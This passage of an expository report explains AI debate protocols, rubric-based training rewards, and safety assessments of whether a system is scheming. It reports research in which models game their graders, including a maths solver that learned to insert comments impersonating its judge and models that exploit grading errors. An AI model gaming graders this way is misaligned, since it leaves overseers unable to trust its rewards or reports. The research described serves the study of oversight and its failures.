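A panel can grade the memory-sharing clinic's six premises, but a single factual premise may need a long argument to support it. A value model's argument for the forecast that couples would feel closer might rest on dozens of findings about memory, trust and marriage, each of which depends on further claims about how researchers measured it. Nobody would have time to grade them all. *Debate* is a way to check such an argument without reading all of it. Two AI systems argue over the answer, and a person judges only the small claim that their dispute narrows to.

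In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information, and one side's win is the other's loss. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything else about the two places, because each side goes straight to the point it expects to be decisive.

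A small version of another of their examples shows how little the judge may have to do. Alice says there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many of them are below 500. Bob points out which half she miscounted, she splits that half in two and gives new counts, and they repeat this. After about ten rounds they are arguing about one number, perhaps 527, which Alice counted as prime. The judge divides it by 17, gets 31, and rules against her.

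Debate works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They proved that a judge with limited time can settle a very large class of problems through debate, but they assumed the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half Alice has miscounted. A real opponent might know that her total is wrong without knowing where the mistake is.

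### A flaw that neither debater could locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments with human debaters and human judges. The questions were physics problems, including some about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The researchers chose judges who had answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Such judges could follow an argument but probably couldn't have answered the main question alone.

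At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or by changing what they meant partway through, so Barnes and Christiano tightened the rules. Debaters had to support each answer with a few smaller claims, then choose one of those to argue about in the next round. If a debater's wording was in dispute, the opponent could question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point, which made it harder to change the meaning later.

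Even under these rules, a dishonest debater could often produce what the researchers call an *obfuscated argument*, which has a fatal error that is very hard to find. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being false, and nearly every step that anyone checked was sound.

Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, someone could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied. They published examples but no success rate. When a reader asked under their post whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". So their work shows that the problem came up among capable people who were trying to avoid it, but not how often it would come up elsewhere.

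### The number with hidden factors

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, so it must have prime factors, but nobody has publicly identified them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, on the premises that it has none below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one premise is false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to know where the factors are. The security of a widely used form of encryption depends on finding such factors being practically impossible.

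The debater could also divide the possible factors into 100 ranges and claim that each range contains no actual factor. Since the number has only two prime factors, at least 98 of the 100 claims would be true. Counting primes by halves worked because Bob could count the primes in each half himself. Here he knows that the conclusion is false, but how he knows this doesn't help him find where the argument fails.

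The two-premise version also causes a problem if graders work separately. One might reasonably put the chance that there are no small factors at 50 percent, and another might give the same chance that there are no large factors. Multiplying these gives a 25 percent chance that both premises are true, although the test has already ruled that out. Barnes and Christiano changed their rules so that a debater could answer a question on the assumption that an earlier claim was true, for example by saying "if there are no small factors, there must be a large one".

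Without a debater who can find the flaw, the judge has to check steps at random. In a 100-step argument with one flaw, checking ten random steps finds it 10 percent of the time, and finding it 90 percent of the time takes 90 checks. Nor do clean results prove much. A judge who starts out thinking that the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw should be only about 53 percent sure that it's sound after ten clean checks:

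1 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.53

Random checks are much more useful when an argument would fail only if it had many mistakes. If 20 of the 100 steps were false, ten checks would find at least one of them about 90 percent of the time.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) mentions Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted laws containing a few phrases that gave him enormous power, which the legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. Moses knew where those phrases were, so an equally skilled lawyer on the other side might well have found them. An obfuscated argument is harder to expose because even its author doesn't know which step is false.

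### Why an honest argument can look the same

Judges can't just distrust long arguments, because honest debaters sometimes need them. An expert often reaches an answer quickly with concepts and instincts that a lay judge doesn't have. To justify the answer, the expert must replace each shortcut with steps the judge can follow. Barnes and Christiano published parts of two honest physics arguments, each of which already had about 30 claims and was less than half finished. In some of the smallest claims, the debaters disagreed only about whether the probability was 96 or nearly 100 percent. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

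Small differences like these matter in a long argument. If 100 independent steps are each 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 percent each, it is 90 percent. Few people could look at one claim about buoyancy and tell whether it was 99 or 99.9 percent likely to be right.

In both kinds of debate, then, the judge hears one side say the steps are reliable enough and the other say there is probably a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks will be right if the argument is honest, and almost every step will be right if it's obfuscated.

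RSA-2048 is an easier case than the physics questions, as Barnes and Christiano admit. The honest debater could probably persuade a judge that finding factors is known to be hard, whereas mathematicians can check a proof that the test works. In physics, an expert who has solved many problems may have only a feeling that an approach is needlessly messy. That feeling may be good evidence, but the expert can't easily defend it step by step. Kass said much the same about revulsion at cloning. But unlike people who feel that revulsion, physicists have been able to compare their instincts with the answers to problems they have solved.

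### True claims that mislead together

A dishonest debater can also make claims that are all true but give a false impression. Under the structured rules, the honest debater had to dispute one of the claims and would lose whichever one they chose.

Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding what they call a *meta-debate* question to every round, about which answer is better given the questions and answers in that round. The honest debater can accept every claim and argue about this question instead. Ought's rebutter could have used it to point out the gap in the short claim tree about the banned film.

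For the clinic, the added question would be whether the six premises support approval. An opponent could then bring up the sister's secret without attacking the consent premise, which is true. The opponent has a reason to look for omissions, unlike graders with a blank line for "anything else". But the judge has to see the premises alongside the verdict, which brings back the risk of belief bias.

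The question doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because in those the claims really would support the answer if they were all true.

### A debater who only has to estimate

A debater could avoid obfuscated arguments by writing out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. The opponent would then point to one bad step, and the judge would check it. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full version may be far too long for even an AI system to produce. Splitting the argument a little at a time avoids that work, but it makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

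The same post discusses letting Bob test whether Alice can do what she claims. If she says she knows which ranges contain no factors, he can multiply two large primes of his own, give the product to a fresh copy of Alice, and see whether the copy gets the answer right. This works only if Bob can make up questions that look exactly like the real ones and to which he knows the answers, and the post describes other problems for which he can't.

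*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes Bob's task. Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely the claim is to be true.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims that would establish her answer.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
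4. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low, and says which.
5. They split that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains points when she correctly predicts whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, judged against his later estimates or the person's view at the end. She loses points when she gets the direction wrong.

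Alice might support a false conclusion with four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, without either side being able to tell which. Under the old rules, Bob had to name the false one, and he would have been wrong three times out of four. Now he can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 25 percent chance of being false. Alice can't give a better estimate, so she can't reliably exploit his, whichever subclaim she picks. If her argument were sound and Bob still gave its subclaims low probabilities of being true, she could correctly say that his estimates were too low.

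The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover can come out ahead against any estimator if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable in a sense explained below. Second, for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator who can keep the prover's average winnings low without using vastly more computing power than she does, even if her argument is unstable.

The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still get a particular one wrong. It also applies only when each split produces a few subclaims, because each extra subclaim multiplies the bound on the estimator's work by more than eight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists, but their method of constructing one requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training found one as good.

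### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is *stable* if small doubts about its subclaims can cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. Here ρ is a fixed number, and the smaller it is, the more stable the argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Say there are 60 studies and 40 of them favour the drug. The drug loses its majority only if at least ten of those 40 are wrong. If each has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the expected number of wrong studies is at most 40ε, so the chance that ten or more are wrong is at most

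40ε / 10 = 4ε

With a 2 percent chance of error in each study, the conclusion has at most an 8 percent chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps all being true, ρ is 100. The conclusion could then be certainly false even though each step has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong. This happens if exactly one step is always wrong and nobody knows which.

Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With three levels of splitting, developers would need on the order of 4³ = 64 debates for a useful training signal when ρ is 4, and 100³ = 1 million when ρ is 100.

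The condition was hard to state correctly. In an earlier version of the paper, the definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

It's debatable how much of the original problem this removes. The paper's title refers to "avoiding" obfuscation, but the abstract uses the weaker word "mitigate". The result is an advance for anyone mainly worried about false arguments, because an estimator can resist an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. But Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that would give people access to all of a model's knowledge. Prover-estimator debate still can't tell obfuscated arguments apart from unstable arguments for a true answer, and it rejects both, even when the true answer has no other arguments in its favour.

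How much this matters depends on how often a true answer has no stable argument. Scientific conclusions often rest on several independent lines of evidence, and an honest debater could look for more. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, but a computer can check a formal proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most important questions resemble one of these two kinds. A possible exception is a translation by a model that learned to translate the language just by reading large amounts of it. The translation might be right even though the model could give no short argument for it.

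Whether rejecting an unstable argument is cautious depends on which side has to make the case. If the prover has to show that the clinic's operation is safe, rejecting an unstable argument means that nobody has the operation. But if the clinic may operate unless someone proves the operation dangerous, rejecting an unstable argument about the danger lets the operation go ahead. People who use debate for unprecedented options therefore need to decide which side has the burden of proof.

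### Whether debate helps weaker judges

The 2026 experiments give debate some support, though their arguments were much shorter than those in the physics debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant one. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single adviser argued for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

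The debate group started with a lower score, so it had more room to improve. Its 57.6 percent is also not far above chance. Combining several people's weighted votes raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that fall wasn't statistically significant.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, another criticised them, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. Debate helped in three of five pairings, and a single critique helped about as much as a longer exchange. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings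 are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern may explain some of the mixed results, and developers could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

Training can make judging harder, because models learn what persuades the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model learned to solve maths problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, it learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60 percent of the way through training, almost every answer included them. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7 percent instead of 72.6. The researchers had to limit the critic's length, because otherwise it won almost every debate by writing at great length. Having the solver set out its work in numbered steps, with no critic, did worse than the ordinary format, so dividing an argument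 into steps doesn't automatically make it easier to judge.

People can be swayed in similar ways. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative styles of argument moved the verdicts of 369 human judges 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

None of these experiments had debaters split a claim repeatedly over many rounds, which is where Barnes and Christiano ran into trouble. All of them also used questions with known answers. The researchers who trained the maths solver warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely persuasive reasoning.

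### What carries over to moral arguments

The physics results apply directly to the factual premises in a moral argument, such as the forecast about closeness. That forecast is true or false, and a long argument for it can contain a flaw that nobody finds. A value model should therefore support the forecast with several independent lines of evidence where possible, though lines that look independent can share an assumption.

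The idea of stability also applies to the verdict itself. The clinic's approval depends on three premises (closeness, benefit and liberty), because the total falls below zero if any one of them fails. If each premise has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the approval has at most a probability 3ε of being wrong, which makes it slightly more stable than the conclusion about the drug. But this bound is reassuring only when the doubts are small. If people have a 2 percent doubt about each premise, the chance of error is at most 6 percent, but at 30 percent it could be as high as 90 percent, and people may well doubt a premise like liberty that much.

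It's also less clear what those doubts are about. In the prover-estimator proof, a person's answer to the smallest claim counts as correct by definition. That is reasonable for a question like whether 527 is prime. If the smallest claim is that adults may take risks others would refuse, a good estimator will learn to predict the judge's answer. An estimate of 70 percent might then mean that 70 percent of judges accept the claim, which is useful to know but doesn't settle whether they should.

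Some disagreements may have no faulty step to find. One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post objected that the arguments people care about most are usually between worldviews, and that worldviews are nearly self-consistent, so a person can defend any belief that comes under attack with others. For example, two people debating shared memories might trace their disagreement to whether a couple is two people with separate lives or one shared life. Each could regard the other's starting point as the flaw. The debate would have helped them see what they disagree about, but the judge would still have to pick a side without a step as easy to check as dividing 527 by 17.

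In other moral arguments, every step may be slightly wrong. A value model could generate a series of 100 arrangements, starting with partners who tell each other about their day and ending with partners who permanently share every memory. Each arrangement is a little more open than the last, and graders accept each time that it is no worse. If each is actually 0.08 points worse, too little for anyone to notice, the final arrangement is about 8 points worse than the first.

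An estimator couldn't win by doubting these steps, because the judge would accept any one of them on inspection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic errors in human judgment as a problem they still want to solve. The added question from the physics debates would help more here, because an opponent could use it to argue that many unnoticeable losses can add up to a large one, and ask the judge to compare the first arrangement with the last. But the judge would then have to evaluate permanently shared memories as a whole, which the small steps were meant to avoid.

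## Rubric rewards: when easy criteria make up for a critical one

In the physics debates, a person judged the last small claim. A language model in training produces too many answers for people to judge, so developers have another model grade them. The training method also needs a single number for each answer, called the *reward*, and makes answers with high rewards more likely. Many developers now get this number from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria like those in MoReBench. A model grades each criterion. AMAeval could leave its scores separate, but these grades have to be combined, so the reward is their weighted sum.

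### Why developers turned to checklists

Training with rewards has worked best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer, but software can't check whether medical advice is good. Developers could instead train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this takes many comparisons and that such models tend to pick up on superficial features such as length. Developers could also ask a model for an overall mark out of ten, but then nobody can tell what the mark was based on.

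One of Gunjal and colleagues' examples is the question of how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units, and 4 for explaining why doctors correct the problem only partly at first. Even a small model can check items like these. Rubrics can also help when answers are checkable, because a right-or-wrong reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out.

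Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model with several kinds of reward. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, their best rubric method scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than training on a single overall mark. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was up to 7 percent. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which probably favours a model trained on them, so the smaller gain on the science test is better evidence that the method improves answers in general.

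In the best method, though, the grader read the whole checklist and gave the answer one mark, rather than computing a weighted sum. The rubrics also came from a model that had seen a good reference answer to each question, which nobody would have for an unprecedented option. In a further test on HealthBench, training with rubrics written without reference answers led to a score of 32.0 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for rubrics written with them. Training on an overall mark without a reference answer led to only 23.9 percent.

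### How a sum hides a critical failure

The usual reward is a normalised weighted sum:

*R* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *s* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight. Suppose developers train a value model to design memory-sharing arrangements for couples, using a rubric with one critical criterion and four minor ones.

| Criterion | Weight | Permanent arrangement | Reversible arrangement |
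|---|---|---|---|
| People can leave the arrangement | 3 | No | Yes |
| The clinic explains beforehand whether and how they can leave | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Couples grow closer | 1 | Yes | No |
| Most couples can afford it | 1 | Yes | No |
| A doctor sees each couple every year | 1 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 4/7 | 4/7 |

The two arrangements get the same reward, even though every grade is correct. The reversible one is expensive and disappointing, but couples can leave it. The permanent one traps them for life, but the points it earns for a fair price and an annual appointment make up for the points it loses for that. Adding up points isn't a reliable way to rank these options, because the other benefits are worth much less to someone who can't leave.

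A model in training also has an incentive to choose the permanent arrangement. Making shared memories reversible may be extremely hard, while adding a yearly appointment takes one sentence. The rubric gives three points for reversibility and one for the appointment, regardless of difficulty.

Developers could raise the weight of the critical criterion, which in this example must be above 4 to outweigh all the others together. In a rubric with 30 criteria, if the others had a weight of 1 each, the critical one would need a weight above 29, and each of the others would then make up less than 2 percent of the reward.

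### Scoring higher and answering worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the effect of training on such a sum. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models on medical questions, most with 20 to 30 criteria, and measured the results in two ways. *Coverage* was the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* was the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers had kept out of training, such as whether an answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care.

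With the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer shouldn't bury its advice to see a doctor in a lot of text.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they just reworded an answer.

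They then changed one part of the training at a time. These are the results for the smaller model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42 percent shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
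| Rewritten groups, each with a failure condition | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights made almost no difference, while every change to the combination rule helped. But the test of heavier weights was fairly mild. About 13.5 percent of the criteria were critical, so if all the weights were roughly equal at first, tripling the weights of the critical criteria would still leave them with well under half of the total.

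These scores come from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians slightly less often than physicians agreed with one another. But the decline also appeared when two models compared pairs of medical answers without seeing any criteria. They preferred the untrained model's answer in 66 and 94 percent of the pairs they could decide.

The effect also depended on the subject. On a more general measure of appropriateness, the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in ordinary dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. An argument about values seems closer to medicine, since one missing safeguard can matter more than many good points, but nobody has tested that.

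### Whether the sum or the list is to blame

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had earlier found the same reversal and explained it differently in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on medical questions with a strong grader, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92 percent of criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 percent when it judged the answers as a whole, without the rubrics.

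Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics left out, which this report calls omitted considerations. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent went to avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

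*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* objects that changing only the combination rule, with every criterion kept word for word, recovers part of the loss. The sum is therefore partly to blame, but another result in the paper supports Mahmoud and colleagues. When the researchers added one heavily weighted criterion, requiring the answer to stay on the question and suit the person asking, appropriateness under the plain sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2. That is nearly as much as grouping the original criteria, which had raised it to 34.9. Doing both, with the rewritten groups, raised it to 43.1. The comparison favors the new criterion, which covers nearly the same thing that the physicians' criteria measure, but the two changes clearly address different faults.

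### Criteria that must hold together

The proposed remedy is to sort the checklist's criteria into two to five groups. Scoring within each group is *conjunctive*, meaning that an answer earns the combined weight of the group's criteria if it meets all of them and nothing otherwise. Each group's description also includes a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, which cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

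For the couples, the right to leave and the explanation of how to leave could form one group, worth 4. The other three criteria could form a second group, worth 3. The reversible arrangement then scores 4/7 and the permanent one 3/7, so the reversible arrangement correctly ranks higher.

Grouping also changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose the model's designs let people leave only 10 percent of the time. Under the sum, going from never explaining the exit to always explaining it adds 1/7 to the expected reward, or about 0.14. Under grouping it adds only 4/7 × 0.1, or about 0.06, because the explanation earns nothing unless people can actually leave. If the model already explains the exit 90 percent of the time, always letting people leave is worth 4/7 × 0.9, or about 0.51, compared with 0.43 under the sum. (This assumes that the two criteria are met independently.)

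But failing a different minor criterion can still produce a bad result. If the reversible arrangement brought couples closer but didn't explain the exit, it would complete neither group and score 0, while the permanent arrangement would still score 3/7. The plain sum at least scored the two arrangements equally. Choosing the groups is therefore a moral judgment about which considerations can make up for each other, and graders should assess it too.

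A stricter rule would give a reward of zero to any arrangement that people can't leave. This may be the right rule for a verdict, but it can be hard to train on. In these experiments, the model learns from the differences in reward among eight answers to the same question. If only one design in a hundred lets people leave, all eight will score zero about 92 percent of the time (0.99⁸), and the model will learn nothing from them. When the researchers put all the medical criteria into a single group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets.

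*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) offers a more detailed alternative, in which a graph records which criteria depend on others. The rubric could then give points for explaining the exit only if an exit exists, without affecting the points for a fair price. But someone has to identify these dependencies, and for an unprecedented option, perhaps nobody knows them.

Grouping only partly fixes the problem. Appropriateness was 36.8 with the rewritten groups and 43.1 with the added criterion about staying on the question, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The groups' scores are still added together, so a model can make up for failing one group by passing another. Deleting the most important recommendation also lowered the score by only 2.2 points under the new rule, perhaps because many of the groups had already failed for other reasons.

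### Equal weights with unequal effects

A criterion's weight in the rubric may also differ from its actual influence on the reward. Many graders report how confident they are that an answer meets a criterion, instead of a yes or no. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's *reward gain* as the grader's average score for answers that meet the criterion minus its average score for answers that don't. The criterion's actual influence is its weight multiplied by this gain.

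Suppose a grader gives +10 when there is a yearly appointment and −10 when there isn't, because that is easy to see. Whether people can really leave is harder to establish, so the grader gives +1 when they can and −1 when they can't. Every score has the correct sign. But with weights of 1 for the appointment and 3 for leaving, the appointment can change the total by 20 points and leaving can change it by only 6. An arrangement with only the appointment gets 10 − 3 = 7 points, and one with only the right to leave gets 3 − 10 = −7. This could easily happen with an unprecedented option, where the most important criteria may be the hardest to judge.

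Fan and colleagues found that the gains varied widely in practice. They compared pairs of answers in which one met more criteria than the other. A small grading model ranked 99.0 percent of pairs correctly when the uneven gains favoured the better answer, but only 86.4 percent when they favoured the worse one.

Making all the gains equal lowered the share of groups of answers that the model ranked entirely correctly from 75.3 to 70.3 percent. Stretching the scores of a criterion with a small gain also magnifies the grader's random errors on it. Capping extreme scores instead raised the share from 75.3 to 77.2 percent. With a stronger grader, the cap raised it only from 84.9 to 85.4 percent.

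The cap doesn't solve the problem of the missing exit. Fan and colleagues define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria, so the permanent arrangement, which meets four of the five, would count as better than the reversible one, which meets two. Their method brings the reward closer to a fair count of the criteria met, but counting is the wrong way to judge these arrangements.

### Marking the whole checklist, or leaving the rule to logic

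A grader can read all the criteria and give one overall mark instead of combining separate grades. This did about as well as the grouped criteria in medicine and was the best method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A grader who sees everything at once can notice that an annual appointment doesn't make up for being trapped. Overall marking didn't work as well in science, where it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups. The science criteria required substantial derivations, and the researchers think a long list of such criteria overburdened the grader.

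A more basic drawback of using an overall mark for a value model is that, if the grader is a language model, it decides each time how much the right to leave matters, and nobody has graded that decision. People could no longer overturn the verdict by rejecting a particular weight. When the option is unprecedented, the mark is a holistic judgment by a grader with no experience of it, though the grader at least has a checklist of what to consider.

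At the other extreme, *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to establish simple facts and write the rule for combining them, then leaves the final calculation to a logic program. In one example, a user asks an AI agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, and says that if the trip involves a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent spends $750, but the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on the 15th. The program checks both conditions and rejects the booking because the dates don't match, regardless of how much money the agent saved.

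Across three sets of tests, this method was on average 16.6 percent more accurate than asking a model for a verdict directly. A vote among three leading models decided which answers counted as correct, so the figure measures agreement with those models. Zhou and colleagues say that most of the remaining errors happened when a model split up the user's request or extracted the facts.

Their own example contains an error of the first kind. The user wanted the hotel to start on the day of arrival, but the formal rule requires only that it start no earlier than that day. A booking from 18 March would pass, leaving the traveller without a hotel for two nights. The logic program can guarantee that the rule is applied correctly, but not that the rule is what the user meant. For the couples, it would enforce a right to leave if someone had written that right as a requirement, but it would add up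 points just as correctly if someone had written a sum.

### Why training makes a flawed rule worse

A flawed rule does limited harm in a single decision, because the options being considered may not expose the flaw. In Denver, nobody had designed a bullet to exploit the weighted sum. But training keeps producing new answers and favours the ones that score highest, including those that score highly because the rule is wrong.

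Suppose 1 percent of a value model's designs are like the permanent arrangement and score 4/7. The rest let people leave but meet no other criterion, so they score 3/7. If someone uses the rubric to check a single design, there is a 1 percent chance that it is one the rule overrates. Now suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a permanent design by 1.5. Permanent designs will make up about 57 percent of the total after 12 rounds and 97 percent after 20, even though the rubric and the grader haven't changed.

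The medical experiments show a similar progression. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the training with the weighted sum and tested the model along the way. Appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300. A strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model kept appropriateness at 49.3, but it did so mainly by limiting how much the model learned, and coverage rose only to 28.4.

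They also trained a model to imitate published answers, each of which had the highest rubric score of six. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3. Those answers may have come from a better model, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that using a rubric to choose among a few answers can be much safer than training against it for hundreds of steps.

Models can also learn to exploit grading mistakes during training. Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak grader in training, then had the stronger panel check the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied at each stage. In medicine, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. The grader often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, and its rewards kept rising even after the panel's scores stopped improving.

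Better grading can fix that problem without fixing the combination rule. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a grader to study how models exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects exploitation by comparing the training grader's scores with those of a stronger grader using the same criteria. Neither approach would detect a problem with the permanent arrangement, because a perfect grader would also give it 4/7. *Rubric Dropout* also proposes a remedy, which is to leave out some criteria at random at each step. This stops a model from training on exactly the same list twice, but the remaining criteria can still make up for one another.

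*RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair faulty rubrics before training starts, which is also when a combination rule is easiest to test. Developers could take a design that people consider acceptable, remove the right to leave, add a few small benefits and see whether the reward goes up. If it does, training will probably lead the model to make the same trade. Developers should also keep some criteria out of training, as the researchers did with the physicians' criteria, and stop training if those scores start to fall. For an unprecedented option, though, both checks work only for critical criteria that somebody has already thought of.

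## A safety assessment built from findings that share an assumption

In Denver, the weighted sum arguably counted a bullet's penetration twice. Double counting could do far more harm when a developer is deciding whether to deploy an AI system more capable than any before it. Nobody has experience with such a system, so people have to judge it from test results and other findings. Even if each finding is sound, people can greatly underestimate the danger if the findings all depend on the same unproven assumption.

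Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, make this argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They examine a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research into whether their successors are safe. Each generation of agents helps people produce an *overall safety assessment* of the next, an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimated probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new system, which then helps assess the one after it.

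Developers can't check the estimate by putting the system where it could do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, measurements of the system's internal states, and experiments on weaker models trained to misbehave.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that the next system isn't scheming. Together, the papers make the risk seem very low. But all ten may depend on the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans. If the theory is wrong, all ten could fail at once.

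Invented figures show how much the assumption could matter. Suppose people initially think the system is as likely to be safe as not, and each finding doubles the odds that it is safe.

1. If the findings are independent, ten doublings take the odds to 1,024 to 1. The probability that the system is safe is 1,024/1,025, or 99.9 percent.
2. Now suppose all ten findings depend on one assumption that is 80 percent likely to be true. If it is true, the answer is still 99.9 percent. If it is false, the findings are no evidence either way, and the answer stays at 50 percent.
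3. The overall probability is therefore 0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 90 percent.

The risk is about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent, which could easily change the decision. If wrongly deploying the system is 99 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, the developer should be more than 99 percent sure that it's safe before deploying it. Only the 0.1 percent estimate meets that standard.

| Number of findings | Risk if they are independent | Risk if they share the assumption |
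|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 37% |
| 3 | 11% | 19% |
| 5 | 3% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 10.0% |

Increasing the number of findings from ten to twenty hardly reduces the risk if the new ones depend on the same assumption. Research that raised the probability of the assumption from 80 to 95 percent would cut the risk to 2.6 percent with only the original ten findings.

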